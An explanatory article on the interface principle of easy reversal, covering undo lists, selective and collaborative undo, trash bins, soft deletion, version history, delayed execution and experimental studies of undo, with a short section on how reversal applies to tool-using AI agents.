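# Easy reversal in interface design and what it teaches about AI agents

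## What does easy reversal mean, and what is it meant to achieve?

Easy reversal is the interface design principle that people should be able to take back an action quickly and easily. The best-known example is the undo command in a word processor. Cancel buttons follow the same principle, as do trash bins, which hold deleted files until someone empties them. The idea spread around 1980, when people without technical training began to write and file documents on computers, and two of the best-known lists of design guidelines now include it. It has new importance because some software now edits files and sends messages for its owner, who may not be watching.

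### The rule and its reasons

The most familiar wording comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2016), in *The Eight Golden Rules of Interface Design*, a list he first published in 1985 and has since revised. Rule six is to permit easy reversal of actions, as far as possible. He says this relieves anxiety, because users know they can undo errors, and encourages them to explore unfamiliar options.

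Both benefits come from what people believe about a system before anything goes wrong, so people can get them without ever pressing the undo key. A false belief that actions can be undone would produce the same benefits as a true one.

Shneiderman's rule also covers how much one reversal should undo. It may take back one action, one piece of data entry, or a whole series of actions that belong together, such as filling in a name and address. The right unit depends on the error. A clerk who has mistyped one digit of a postcode wants to change that digit, but one who has filled in the wrong customer's address wants to clear the whole block at once.

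Shneiderman derived his rules from experience and says they need validation and tuning in each field of use. The rule's popularity is not experimental evidence for its two benefits.

### Where the idea comes from

Shneiderman (1982) had already included reversibility in a broader style of interface, described in *The future of interactive systems and the emergence of direct manipulation*. In this style, the screen shows the object of interest, physical actions replace a complex command language, and the user works through rapid, incremental, reversible actions.

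A year later, in *Direct Manipulation*, an article based partly on a talk, Shneiderman explained how he had arrived at this. He had spoken with enthusiastic users of systems such as full-screen text editors and video games, and looked for what the systems had in common. A video game player who has moved a spaceship too far to the left simply moves it back to the right. The player sees the result at once and the remedy is obvious, so the game needs no error messages. Shneiderman advised designers to give every operation a natural inverse of this kind. He treated a special UNDO command, which cancels the previous command or sequence of commands, as an alternative. He wrote that easy reversal reduces users' anxiety about making mistakes or destroying a file. His evidence was users' enthusiasm for these systems, and he did not measure anxiety.

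In this early picture, most reversal needs no undo command. Dix, Mancini and Levialdi (1996), in *Alas I am Undone*, call this implicit undo and point out that it works only while small actions have small effects. But people use computers to get large effects from small actions. Someone who selects a whole document to change its font can touch the delete key by accident and lose everything. No ordinary action of similar size will bring the text back, and forbidding large deletions wouldn't solve the problem, since people sometimes want them. On this account, the undo command exists to reduce a risk that powerful commands create.

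Designers of text editors had reached a similar view from practice. Good (1981), in *Etude and the Folklore of User Interface Design*, described Etude, an editor and formatter under development at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its designers worried about what they called the anxiety factor. Newcomers who cannot predict what a command will do come to fear an unrecoverable error and grow timid. To reduce this anxiety, the designers gave Etude a help key, a cancel key that stopped an operation in progress, and an undo key that reversed completed operations. Good thought undo was probably the most important of the three for relieving anxiety. When visitors to a demonstration asked what would happen if they did something, the team could suggest trying it and undoing the result if it was wrong. Good thus described both of the benefits that Shneiderman listed four years later.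 However, he called most interface guidelines of the time folklore based on designers' experience or gut feelings, and Etude's own usability experiment had not yet been run.

The usability consultant Jakob Nielsen took up the same idea under a different name. In 1990 he and Rolf Molich published heuristic evaluation, a method in which reviewers check an interface against a short list of principles. One of these is "user control and freedom". *Heuristic Evaluation* (Müller-Birn, 2023), which teaches the principle in its older wording, says that people often choose functions by mistake and need a clearly marked emergency exit from the unwanted state that doesn't require a long dialog. It also says that interfaces should support undo and redo. *User Control and Freedom*, a poster from Nielsen Norman Group, the consultancy Nielsen co-founded, adds that people gain a sense of freedom and confidence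 when they can easily back out of a process.

Shneiderman treats reversal separately from control, which is the subject of his seventh rule. Nielsen includes undo under control, along with the cancel button and the exit. His main concern is that nobody should get stuck, and undo is one of several ways out.

### Slips and mistakes

How much easy reversal helps depends on the kind of error. *Design rules based on analyses of human error* defines slips as cases where the user's intention was proper but the results did not conform to it. In a mistake, the user carries out a wrong intention as planned. Johnson (2020), in *Designing with the Mind in Mind*, describes mistakes as errors of conscious decision.

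MIT's *Lecture 7 Safety*, the notes for a course on interface design, contains a good example of a slip. In the text editor vi, the command ":w" saves a file and ":wq" saves it and quits. A user who only wants to save may type ":wq" out of habit. The program closes, and the user sees the slip immediately.

The other example is a meeting-scheduling website where people drag the mouse over the hours when they are free. Half the members of one group marked the hours when they were busy instead, and the scheduling had to start over. The lecture notes leave open whether this was a slip or a mistake, but it fits the definition of a mistake better. The members presumably marked the hours they meant to mark but misunderstood what the marks stood for, and nothing on their screens looked wrong to them.

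People usually catch an error by noticing that the result differs from what they intended, so slips are easier to catch than mistakes, which often produce the intended result. *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (Alexander, 1998) reviews experiments that mostly support this. In one from 1984, Carl Martin Allwood had sixteen people think aloud while they solved two statistics problems. They noticed 87% of their errors of execution, which correspond to slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a solution method.

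In another experiment, from 1987, Antonio Rizzo and colleagues watched sixteen people work with a database under two conditions and counted 1,277 errors, of which the participants caught 1,097. In one condition, participants failed to notice 5% of their slips and lapses (forgotten steps), compared with 32% of the mistakes they made while reasoning about an unfamiliar problem. In the other condition, the figures were 16% and 18%. Slips are therefore much easier to notice than mistakes in some tasks but only slightly easier in others, and both experiments were small.

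Alexander's own study used aviation incident reports. Pilots had reported few slips. Most of the errors were lapses and mistakes, and in most of those cases the pilot needed help from air traffic control to find the error. She suggests that pilots correct their slips before anything worth reporting happens. That is plausible, but if she is right, the reports cannot show how many slips there were. *Behind Human Error* summarises research on nuclear power plant emergencies that found a similar pattern. When operators had misjudged the state of the plant, the correction came mainly from other crew members who brought a fresh point of view.

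Undo therefore repairs slips well, but it repairs mistakes only if somebody discovers them in time. Thimbleby (1991) points out that undo is useful only if the user knows that something has gone wrong and the system can reverse it. *Human-Computer Interaction*, the textbook by Dix, Finlay and colleagues, notes that a single-step undo helps only a user who recognises the error before doing anything else. Longer undo histories relax this limit, but in Etude, where the user chose from a menu of preceding operations how far back to go, undoing an old mistake also undid everything done since. Legitimate changes made after the action that someone wants to undo are called later work, and they are why a mistake found after a week is much harder to reverse than a slip found after a second. Good already doubted whether it makes sense to undo one isolated operation from many minutes ago, when the context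 may have changed completely.

### Going back and going forward

Dix, Finlay and their co-authors define recoverability as the ability to reach a desired goal after recognising an error, and they distinguish two directions of recovery. Backward recovery returns the system to an earlier state, from which the user continues, as when a writer presses undo to restore a passage deleted by a stray keystroke. Forward recovery accepts the current, bad state and works from there towards the goal. It is the only option for someone whose house of cards has collapsed and must be rebuilt.

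Under the related principle of commensurate effort, an effect that is hard to undo should also be hard to produce. For example, if an operating system makes deleted files hard to recover, deleting a file should take more effort than renaming one.

The distinction between the two directions depends on how the task is defined. *Error Recovery Representations in Interactive System Development* (Jambon, 1997) shows this with the house of cards. If the task was to place one card, the collapse cannot be undone, but if it was to build an eight-level house, the builder can pick up all the cards and return to exactly where the task began, which is backward recovery. Rebuilding then counts as a new attempt.

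Jambon also disputes that going back is always best for the user. Undo removes the effect of an error, but the user must then redo the work. Suppose someone drawing a circle in a graphics program forgets to hold down the shift key and gets an oval. Undoing and redrawing gives a perfect circle, but the user has to draw it twice. Dragging the oval into a rough circle is quicker and may be good enough. He therefore proposes to compare recoveries by how much extra work they require from the user and how far the final state falls short of the intended one.

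In some systems, the available means of recovery depend on how much time is left. Jambon gives the example of a pilot who forgets to extend the landing gear on the final approach. At first, the pilot can simply extend it and land. Later, there is no time to do so, and the pilot must climb away and try the landing again, which takes more fuel and effort. Once the aircraft is on the runway, no recovery is possible. The same action can thus be easy to reverse at first, harder a little later, and finally irreversible.

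### Undo as a command and as an intention

The word "undo" has two meanings, and the difference shows when several people share a document. Dix gives an example in which Alison makes a change, Brian makes one, and then Alison presses undo. The program could reverse the latest change, which is Brian's, or Alison's own latest change. A program can easily identify the most recent change, but in most shared editors Alison would expect her own to be reversed. A single person faces the same difficulty after making two changes and realising that the first was wrong.

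Abowd and Dix (1992) studied shared editors of this kind and concluded in *Giving undo attention* that designers should treat undo as a user intention to support rather than a command to implement. *Reflections on Undo*, by Mancini, Dix and Levialdi, explains the distinction. For the system, undo is a function whose effect differs between programs, while for the user it is the intention to recover a past situation, which any function may serve. A writer who retypes a deleted word has undone the deletion in this sense without using the undo command. If Alison's button removes Brian's paragraph, she has used the command without achieving what she intended.

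Given this distinction, a system should be judged by whether people can get back to the situation they have in mind, by whatever route. An undo button in the menu is weak evidence of that by itself. Mancini and her co-authors cite experiments in which experienced users of Microsoft Word, whose undo function is fairly simple, had great difficulty predicting what it would do in some contexts.

### When someone else acts

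An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools that read or change things outside it. Each use of a tool, such as deleting a file or sending an email, is a tool call. Before some of these calls run, the agent's software may show a person an approval prompt, a request to allow or refuse the call. The principle of easy reversal assumes that one person acts, notices the error and reverses it. With an agent, the model acts, a person who did not perform the action may or may not notice that it was wrong, and either of them might try to reverse it. The question is how much of what designers and researchers have learned about reversal still applies when these roles are divided.

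## How do undo, trash bins and soft deletion work?

Nearly every way to reverse an action relies on information the program saved before or while it acted. Usually, undo in an editor uses a list of recent commands, a trash bin keeps the deleted file itself, and version history keeps copies of whole documents. The exception is delayed execution, in which the program waits before acting and the user only has to cancel.

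### Inverse commands and saved states

A program can undo an action by running an inverse command, which has the opposite effect, or by restoring a copy of the data saved before the action.

To reverse an action, a program needs only the information that the action destroyed. In *A Framework for Undoing Actions in Collaborative Systems*, Prakash and Knister give the example of deleting the tenth character of a text. The inverse is to insert a character at position ten, but the program can do that only if it stored the deleted character. The GNU project's manual for programmers who extend its text editor, Emacs, lists what the editor stores for each kind of change. When text is inserted, Emacs stores where it begins and ends. When text is deleted, Emacs stores the text itself and its position. To undo pasting a hundred pages, it therefore needs to store only two numbers, but to undo deleting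 them, it needs to store all hundred pages.

Many commands change a value, such as a colour or a font size, and undoing them requires the old value. *Reusable Hierarchical Command Objects* (Myers and Kosbie, 1996) describes how Amulet, a toolkit for writing graphical programs, stores this value. Each operation creates a command object, which records the new value, the old value and the objects that changed. To undo a colour change, Amulet swaps the two values.

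Undo by inverse command fails if the program did not save the necessary information in time. Suppose someone replaces every "colour" in a document with "color". If the document already contained "color" in some places, replacing every "color" with "colour" would also change words that the original command never touched. To undo the command correctly, the program needs a list of the places it changed. *CoAgent* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating several AI agents, gives the example of deleting a whole database, after which nothing in the system contains the information needed to rebuild it. Every tool in that system therefore has one part that saves whatever the inverse will need, a second that performs the action, and a third that reverses it. For the database, the first part saves a copy of its structure and all its rows.

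Restoring a saved state is simpler, because the program does not have to know what the action did. But copies usually take more space, and restoring one undoes everything that has changed since, including changes worth keeping. In a test in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), restoring a whole file to reverse one edit also erased a later edit to a different paragraph. A three-way merge, which compares the file before the first edit, just after it and now, kept the later edit.

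Prakash and Knister say that databases typically use saved states to cancel unfinished work, while editors usually run inverse commands because this is more efficient. Some programs use both. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a tool in which an AI agent edits a programmer's files. OpenDev keeps a log of the last 50 file operations, and a single command reverses the latest one, either by deleting a file the agent created or by restoring the saved copy of a file it changed or deleted. Because the log covers only operations that the agent performed through its own tools, OpenDev also saves snapshots of the project in a hidden store, separate from the programmer's own version control.

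### The undo list and the redo list

In linear undo, which most editors use, people take back commands strictly in reverse order. Apple's *Undo manager*, a retired guide for programmers, explains the usual mechanism. Whenever the program changes something, it registers the opposite operation on an undo list. When the user chooses Undo, the program takes the latest operation off that list, runs it, and registers its opposite on a second list, the redo list. Redo does the same with the two lists swapped. Any new change by the user empties the redo list.

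Suppose a writer pastes five paragraphs into a document, A to E, then undoes twice and types a single character, F:

| What the writer does | Undo list | Redo list (next item first) | Text on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes five paragraphs | A B C D E | empty | A B C D E |
| Chooses Undo | A B C D | E | A B C D |
| Chooses Undo again | A B C | D E | A B C |
| Types one character | A B C F | empty | A B C F |

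Neither Undo nor Redo will now bring back D and E, which the writer may never have wanted to remove. Stewen and Kleppmann (2024), in *Undo and Redo Support for Replicated Registers*, say that people often undo several steps just to look at an earlier version and then redo everything. One stray keystroke in between is enough to lose the undone work, which is partly why Dix and colleagues question whether undo makes a system less risky to use.

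Designers accept this loss to keep the commands simple. Stewen and Kleppmann explain that if the program kept the old redo list, then after undoing F the writer could redo either F or D, and Redo would no longer have one obvious meaning. The history would become a tree with two branches. The text editor Vim keeps such a tree, but Stewen and Kleppmann call this unusual, and their own design follows the mainstream approach.

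Prakash and Knister describe other solutions. Interlisp, an early programming system, kept D and E available after F, so the writer could redo them and get A B C F D E. But the only way to return to the original five paragraphs without F was to undo F and then repeat D and E by hand.

GNU's *Undo*, a page of the Emacs user manual, describes another solution, which is to add the undo commands themselves to the history. In the example, the history becomes A, B, C, D, E, undo-E, undo-D, F. If the writer now undoes three times, Emacs reverses F, then undo-D and then undo-E, which brings back all five paragraphs. Nothing is lost as long as Emacs keeps the records, but the behaviour can be confusing. If someone undoes a few steps, moves the cursor and undoes again, the second round reverses the first.

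Undo histories are also limited. By default, Emacs starts to discard old undo records when they exceed 160,000 bytes. It always keeps the record of the latest change unless that record alone exceeds about 24 million bytes, in which case Emacs discards it and warns the user. In *Selective Undo Support for Painting Applications* (2015), Myers, Lai and colleagues found that the history panel of the image editor Photoshop kept 20 steps by default and lost them all when the user closed the file. One artist they interviewed said, "If you rely on history, you're asking to get burned by it."

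### What counts as one step

Undo would be tedious if it removed one typed letter at a time, so programs group small changes into steps. Emacs normally places a boundary before each command, and one undo goes back to the previous boundary. For typed letters, it places a boundary only at every twentieth letter, so one undo can remove up to twenty. According to Apple's current documentation, its undo manager automatically groups all changes made during one pass of the event loop, the cycle in which a program collects and handles input. *RaivenTracks* (2026) describes a tool for making charts in conversation that waits for a pause. When someone drags a slider, its value changes many times, and the tool records one step once the slider has been still for 300 milliseconds.

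None of these methods depends on what the user was trying to do. Amulet comes closer because it groups small commands under larger ones. When a user chooses a font size and style in a dialog box, Amulet attaches those commands to the change-font command that runs when the user presses OK. It also lets users undo part of a step, such as by restoring one of ten objects they deleted at once. Even so, the program's steps may not match the user's. Dix, in *Moving Between Contexts*, mentions evidence that users and system designers have different ideas of which actions belong together.

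Most programs leave scrolling, selecting and moving the cursor out of the undo list. These actions do not change the document, and if they were recorded, users would have to undo many trivial steps to reach an edit. In a linear system, recording them would also clear the redo list, so a writer who undid three steps and then scrolled down to look at the result could no longer redo them.

When undo leaves out selection, however, someone who has carefully selected thirty objects can lose the selection with one misplaced click and cannot undo the mistake. For this reason, Myers and Kosbie let Amulet users undo scrolling and selection. Thirty years later, in *Intelligent Interaction Techniques (IIxT)*, Myers (2026) still wished that ordinary software allowed this, and that people could undo moving or closing a window. He also wrote that many operations people could undo in desktop programs can't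 be undone in web and mobile applications.

### Removing an old command and keeping newer ones

Linear undo can't reverse a mistake made ten steps ago without also undoing the good work done since. Selective undo reverses one old command and leaves the later ones in place. *A selective undo mechanism for graphical user interfaces based on command objects* (Berlage, 1994) proposes doing this by applying the old command's reversal to the current state, if that is meaningful. The mechanism depends only on the command and the current state, not on what happened in between. Berlage argued that users find this more natural.

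Prakash and Knister use a circle of radius 6 to show how such a scheme can go wrong. The user doubles the radius to 12 and then sets it to 4. If the user undoes the doubling and the program simply runs the inverse operation, it halves the radius to 2, a size the circle never had. Undoing the second command as well gives a radius of 12, while undoing the second command before the doubling gives 6, which is correct. The order matters because the second command depends on the first.

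Systems can handle such a dependency in several ways. Prakash and Knister's system refuses to undo the doubling until the user has undone the later command. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for tracking changes to data, says that undoing a value that someone has since overwritten should have no effect, so the circle would keep its radius of 4. Both results are defensible, but a user who has not read the manual would have trouble predicting either.

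The meaning of "undo" becomes unclear when a later command copies the result of an earlier one. In *Modeling Dependencies for Cascading Selective Undo*, Cass and Fernandes give the example of a writer who types "hello", makes it italic, pastes a copy elsewhere, and then undoes only the italics. Under the inverse model, the program applies the opposite command to the original word, and the pasted copy stays italic. Under the script model, the program produces the result that would have followed if the writer had never used italics, so both words lose them.

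Myers, Lai and colleagues asked nine Photoshop users what they would expect undo to do in two imagined cases. In the first, someone draws a star, duplicates it several times and then undoes the drawing of the first star. All nine thought the copies should stay, which fits the inverse model. In the second, someone recolours the star before duplicating it and then undoes the recolouring. Eight of the nine expected the copies to change colour too, which fits the script model. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency, most participants agreed that their preference would depend on the situation. Nine people's answers about imagined cases can't establish how common each expectation is, but they suggest that neither model will suit users all the time.

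Sometimes undoing an old command leaves later ones with nothing to act on. In another example from Cass and Fernandes, a programmer creates a class called Car, a template for objects in a program, and then adds a method called fillTank to it. If the programmer undoes the creation of Car, fillTank no longer has a class to belong to. Berlage's scheme forbids this undo. Cass and Fernandes propose cascading undo, in which the program also undoes dependent commands until the result makes sense, and the user can see and override what it does. A cascade can remove a lot of good work, and it finds only the dependencies that someone has described to the program. Cass and Fernandes mention a designer who renames a class from X to Y and then creates a method called addYListener. Perhaps only the designer knows that the two names are connected.

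Myers wrote in 2026 that very few commercial systems offer selective undo and that clumsy interfaces have always held it back. Emacs has a limited form, which undoes the latest change within a selected stretch of text. The Photoshop users instead put parts of a picture on separate layers if they expected to change their minds, or saved copies of the whole file. When the researchers asked them to reverse something that was not on its own layer, they usually started from scratch.

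### Undo with several writers

Undo in a shared document is a form of selective undo, because a colleague may have acted since the user's last command. If Brian edits the document after Alison, she still expects undo to reverse her own edit. Dix calls this local undo, while global undo reverses the latest command by anyone. He and Abowd found that local undo has a clear meaning when the two commands commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. The program can then treat Alison's edit as if it had come last and reverse it.

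In text, one edit can shift the position of another, even when the two are unrelated. Dix's example starts with the sentence "Alison is and Brian is", with a gap after each "is". Alison inserts "beautiful" after the 24th character, to describe Brian. Brian then inserts "adorable" after the 10th character, to describe Alison. His eight letters push her word to the right, so it begins after the 32nd character. If Alison presses undo and the program deletes the nine characters after the 24th, it removes "rian is b" and leaves "Alison is adorable and Beautiful."

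The program must therefore adjust Alison's command for what came after it. Prakash and Knister's program does this one step at a time. To undo command A in the history A B C, it first checks whether A conflicts with B. If not, it works out what A would have looked like if it had come after B, which for text usually means changing the position in the text where A applies. Then it does the same with C. Once A has moved to the end of the history, the program runs the inverse of the adjusted command. If A conflicts with a later command that nobody has undone, the undo fails.

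Prakash and Knister found it hard to decide what counts as a conflict when they built their method into DistEdit, a toolkit for group text editors. They first treated changes to neighbouring characters as conflicts. If Ann deleted a word letter by letter and Bob then typed next to the gap, she could not get back any of her letters, because her last deletion conflicted with Bob's typing and each earlier deletion conflicted with the next. Users did not understand why undo failed. When the designers stopped treating neighbouring changes as conflicts, undo sometimes gave wrong results. For example, after someone deleted "b" and "c" from "abcd" and undid both deletions, the text could come back as "acbd". They solved this by storing a unique marker for the place of each change. Conflicts are easier to define in drawing programs, because each shape has its own identity and does not move when someone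 edits another.

If two people change the same thing, no adjustment helps, and the designers have to decide whose change to keep. Stewen and Kleppmann tested six products: Google Sheets, Google Slides, the online versions of Excel and PowerPoint, the design tool Figma and the whiteboard Miro. In their standard case, user A turns a black rectangle red, user B turns it green, and then A presses undo. In five of the products, the rectangle turns black, which also removes B's later change. If A then chooses redo, the rectangle turns green again. Miro prevents the loss of B's change by disabling A's undo once B has changed the rectangle.

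Stewen and Kleppmann think that most products chose local undo because global undo assumes that people notice each other's changes. With global undo, a user might press undo and see no effect because the program had reversed a colleague's edit on another page. This is a good reason to prefer local undo when people work in different places, but it does not justify erasing B's later edit to the same rectangle. A does see the rectangle change, though she may not realise that B chose the green deliberately.

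No program can detect every way that colleagues' edits depend on each other. Prakash and Knister imagine one author rewriting a paper's abstract and another changing a later section to match. Undoing the first edit may make the later section wrong, even though the two edits are pages apart. Abowd and Dix recommend that a system not block an undo if the user could get the same result by ordinary editing, and experience with DistEdit supported this. On that principle, the program should restore the old abstract and leave the authors to notice any mismatch with the later section.

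### Trash bins and soft deletion

Undo lists belong to one program and often disappear when it closes. To recover things later, people depend on systems that delay deletion. When someone throws away a file, the operating system moves it to a special folder, the trash bin, and usually records where it came from. The file stays there until someone restores it to its old location, someone empties the bin, or a set retention period runs out.

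The interface designer Aza Raskin praised Gmail for combining a trash bin with undo in his List Apart article *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*. After a user deletes a message, Gmail shows a link that reverses the deletion at once. If the user misses the link, the message is still in the trash. The link is useful partly because it shows what the user deleted. Google Calendar had no such link when Raskin was writing, and he says he sometimes deleted the wrong event and then could not tell which one it had been.

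Web services and databases often use soft deletion. One of the article's readers described a common version, in which each row of a database table has an extra column called "is_deleted". To delete a record, the program sets this column to true, and ordinary searches then leave the record out. Setting the column back to false restores the record. Another reader marked content in the same way and later ran a command that permanently removed all marked rows. Many services do this removal automatically when the retention period ends. Users may never see a trash bin, so they may not know that a support worker could still restore their data.

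Restoring soft-deleted data can conflict with changes made since the deletion. Suppose an online shop soft-deletes a customer's account, and the customer then opens a new one with the same email address. If a support worker restores the old account, two accounts have the same address. Soft deletion also keeps data that some users want gone. One of Raskin's readers raised privacy as an argument against undo, and another replied that the program could show how long the user had to undo the deletion, such as ten minutes, and then delete the data for good.

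Trash bins and deletion marks don't protect against overwriting. If someone opens last year's budget, types this year's figures over it and saves, the old figures won't be in the bin, because no file was deleted.

### Version history

Version history covers that case by keeping earlier copies of a document, or the differences between them. The owner of the budget can open the version from before the change and restore it. Version history cannot recover work that someone typed and erased between two saved versions.

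Restoring an old version also removes all later changes, unless the system merges them in. Well-designed systems therefore keep the newer versions too, so that users can reverse the restoration. RaivenTracks stores versions in a tree. When a user returns to an earlier chart and continues from there, the tool starts a new branch and keeps the old one. A separate undo list holds up to 50 small adjustments to the current chart. Users can thus undo a slider movement without restoring a whole version, and return to an earlier design without undoing each adjustment in turn.

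### Delayed execution

Some actions have no inverse. CoAgent gives the examples of emailing someone outside the system and making a payment. The sender cannot make the recipient forget a delivered email, but can send a correction. This is compensation, a further action that makes up for an effect without erasing it.

Email services offer "undo send" by holding each message for some seconds after the user presses send. If the user presses undo in that time, the service cancels the delivery and returns the message as a draft. The name is a little misleading, because the service has not yet sent anything. This approach needs no inverse operation and no saved copy of the recipient's mailbox, but the user cannot undo the send once the delay ends.

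The delay applies to every message, including those that need no correction. One of Raskin's readers objected that any delay would annoy people who use email for urgent business. Another suggested that the program carry out each deletion only when the user gives the next command. CoAgent also waits for an event instead of a fixed time. It blocks an agent from sending an email or making a payment until all the agents before it in CoAgent's order have finished. Until then, their work could still conflict with that agent's and force it to undo its actions.

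### How the mechanisms compare

The most suitable mechanism depends on how soon people discover the error. A delay of a few seconds can catch a slip, such as pressing send too early, but rarely a mistake. Trash bins, soft deletion and version history last longer, so they can also help someone who discovers a mistake days later.

| Mechanism | What it saves | For how long | Who can restore | What it cannot bring back |
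|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo list in an editor | Inverse commands and the data they need | Up to a limit of steps or bytes, often only until the document closes | The person editing; in most shared editors, each writer for their own actions | In most editors, undone work after a new command has cleared the redo list |
| Trash bin | The deleted item | Until someone empties it or the retention period ends | Anyone with access to the bin | Content that someone overwrote |
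| Soft deletion | The record, marked as deleted | Until the service removes marked records | The user, if the interface allows it; otherwise the service's staff | Records already removed for good, and overwritten values |
| Version history | Copies of the document, or differences between them | As long as the service keeps old versions | Usually anyone with permission to edit | Work that came and went between two saved versions |
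| Delayed execution | The action waiting to run | Usually seconds, or until a set event | The person who started the action | Anything, once the action has run |

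## Does being able to undo help people explore and recover from mistakes?

The obvious way to test Shneiderman's two benefits is to give people the same task with and without undo, then compare what they try, how they feel and how well they do. There are fewer such experiments than the popularity of undo would suggest. Kim, Bao and colleagues (2022) noted with some surprise in *Undoing in human planning* that nobody had studied undoing in experiments on how people plan.

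### Planning a route with and without undo

Kim and colleagues combined two classic puzzles in their task. In the travelling salesperson problem, the solver looks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the knapsack problem, the solver chooses the most valuable items that fit into a limited space. Participants joined dots on a map one after another, trying to connect as many as possible with a fixed length of line. On some trials they could undo any number of moves, and on the others every move was final.

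The task is hard because a start that looks sensible can lead to a poor route. A player who begins with the nearest dots may not have enough line left to reach a larger cluster on the other side of the map. The player has to foresee this unless they can undo, in which case they can draw the route, see where the line runs out, and go back.

Participants benefited from undoing. They undid more often after errors, but they also took back some correct moves, and long pauses tended to come before runs of several undos. People would probably react quickly after clicking on the wrong dot, so the pauses suggest that they were reconsidering the whole route. Kim and colleagues concluded that undo helped people correct errors and explore alternatives, and that people could judge a route better when they could play it out to the end. Finishing a route shows exactly how many dots it connects, so the player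 doesn't have to guess at distances. Participants differed greatly in how often they undid, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's behavior.

*Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* describes a task of the same design, with cities and a road budget, and explains more fully how undoing helps. When participants could reverse their decisions, they planned less thoroughly at first, improved their routes step by step through reversals, and finished with better results. Most reversals corrected errors, and participants corrected large errors more precisely than small ones. The researchers also found signs that people went back when they had reason to suspect an error, not only when one had become obvious.

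Part of the gain is built into the task, because a player with undo can try several routes and keep the best, while a player without it gets one attempt. The experiments show that people use the extra attempts well enough to benefit, which wasn't guaranteed, since someone who kept undoing good moves would gain nothing. They also show that players with undo think less beforehand. That trade-off was worthwhile here because undo was unlimited and carried no penalty, but it may not be in the experiments that penalized undo, which the next section covers.

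### Building towers in virtual reality

The route experiments measured only results, but *Just Undo It* (Rasch, Perzl and colleagues, 2024) also measured how people felt. Thirty-two people worked in pairs in a shared virtual room, and each pair had four minutes to stack blocks into the highest tower they could. Only the final height counted, and tall towers tend to fall over, so a careless move could destroy several minutes of work.

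Each pair worked under eight conditions. In half of them the two people built one tower together, and in the other half each built a separate tower behind a transparent wall. The researchers combined each arrangement with four kinds of undo:

- no undo at all
- selective undo, which rewound only the block the player pointed at
- individual undo, which rewound the player's own moves in reverse order
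- world undo, which rewound everything in the room, including the partner's moves

Participants agreed much more strongly that they could easily recover from their mistakes when they had individual or world undo than when they had neither. They also found the task less demanding, with an average workload of 40.1 out of 100 without undo, 34.4 with individual undo and 34.6 with world undo. With undo, they picked up about 24 blocks per trial instead of 27, presumably because they rebuilt less by hand.

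No kind of undo produced significantly higher towers than having no undo. Among the kinds of undo, the only significant difference in height was between world undo, at 3.38 metres, and selective undo, at 2.82 metres.

Compared with having no undo, undo clearly improved people's sense that they could recover and made the task seem to take less effort. Rasch and colleagues summed up their results by saying that undo increases perceived success but not necessarily actual success, but their data support a narrower claim. Participants felt more successful with individual or world undo than with selective undo, but the analysis found no significant difference in perceived success between any undo and no undo. The same holds for frustration. The questionnaire also asked people how much they enjoyed the undo feature, even after trials that had none, so those answers are hard to interpret.

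The comments participants wrote after each condition come closest to testing the claim about anxiety. Without undo, one wrote that there was "no room for errors" and another felt pressured by not having it. After using individual undo, people wrote that they were "not afraid to make mistakes" and had the "confidence to take risks", as Shneiderman predicted. However, some participants saw a benefit in having no undo because it made them act more thoughtfully. Nobody measured whether those who felt confident took more risks in what they built.

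Selective undo did badly because many blocks fall at once when a tower collapses, and a player who can restore only one block at a time must also remember the right order. One participant said that undoing single cubes "didn't help or made it worse". It was about as much work as building a new tower. Rasch and colleagues conclude that selective undo still suits tasks in which one object can change without disturbing the others.

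World undo worked well for partners building one tower together. When people built separately, one player's correction could erase the other's progress, and participants in that condition reported far more disturbance than in any other. One complained that their partner was constantly undermining their work. Another hesitated to undo a mistake because they didn't want to interrupt their partner. An undo that also reverses other people's work can therefore discourage people from using it to fix their mistakes.

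### Retracing steps in a maze

Müller, Ye and colleagues had already found a similar gap between approval and performance in *UndoPort* (2023). In many virtual worlds, people move by pointing at a spot and teleporting there. To go back, they must physically turn round and teleport again. The researchers added a button that took users back one stop at a time.

They tested it on 24 people with a maze adapted from experiments on the spatial memory of rodents. Eight identical corridors led out of a round room, and each forked at the end, with a coin hidden in one of the two arms. Participants first collected the coins from four open corridors. Then the other four doors opened, and they had to find the remaining coins without wasting time on corridors they had already searched. Nothing in the room showed which way they were facing, so they had to keep track themselves.

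| Average for each coin | Without undo of position | With undo of position |
|---|---|---|
| Forward teleports | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| Distance travelled | 55.6 m | 65.3 m |
| Visits to corridors already searched | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All three differences were significant, but participants did not find the coins significantly faster with undo. They teleported less but mostly replaced those teleports with presses of the undo button, so the total number of movements was about the same.

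Whether undo led people to revisit searched corridors more often depended on what the button restored. When it restored their position but not the direction they had been facing, they averaged 0.6 repeat visits per coin, compared with 0.3 without undo. When it restored both, the increase was no longer significant. Restoring only the position seems to have left people in a familiar place with a wrong idea of where they were heading. They may not have noticed, since they did not report more trouble with orientation overall.

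Even so, 22 of the 24 participants liked being able to undo their position, and participants rated it as helpful and convenient. Several mentioned not having to turn round, which is more comfortable for someone tethered to a computer by a cable, but completion times and error counts don't measure comfort. With samples of 24 and 32 people, both virtual-reality studies could also have missed modest gains in performance.

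### How people go back in their own work

In *A longitudinal study of programmers' backtracking*, Yoon and Myers (2014) examined how often people go back in ordinary work, rather than in tasks designed for experiments. They analysed 1,460 hours of detailed logs of 21 people's code edits. They followed the history of each element of a program and looked for places where it returned to an earlier state, whether through the undo command or by another route. This approach is close to Dix's idea of undo as an intention.

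The study found 15,095 cases of programmers returning code to an earlier state, or 10.3 for every hour of editing. Some involved a single character and others thousands. In 34% of cases, the programmer deleted or retyped code by hand, which a count of undo key presses would have missed.

We know from the logs that people often reverse themselves, but not why. A programmer who restores an old line may have mistyped the new one, or may have tried an idea and dropped it. Akers, Jeffries and colleagues (2012), in *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications*, came closer to the reasons while looking for a cheap way to find flaws in software. They suspected that undo marks the places where people run into those flaws.

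In their first main experiment, 35 people spent fifteen minutes using SketchUp, a 3D drawing program, to build a bridge or a room to given specifications. The researchers logged every undo and erasure and made a short video clip around each one. Afterwards, participants watched their own clips with a partner and explained why they had gone back. All 129 undo episodes that the researchers could interpret involved a usability problem. But 63 of 103 erase episodes involved no problem, because people were clearing away guide lines they had drawn on purpose or stray edges that the program leaves behind.

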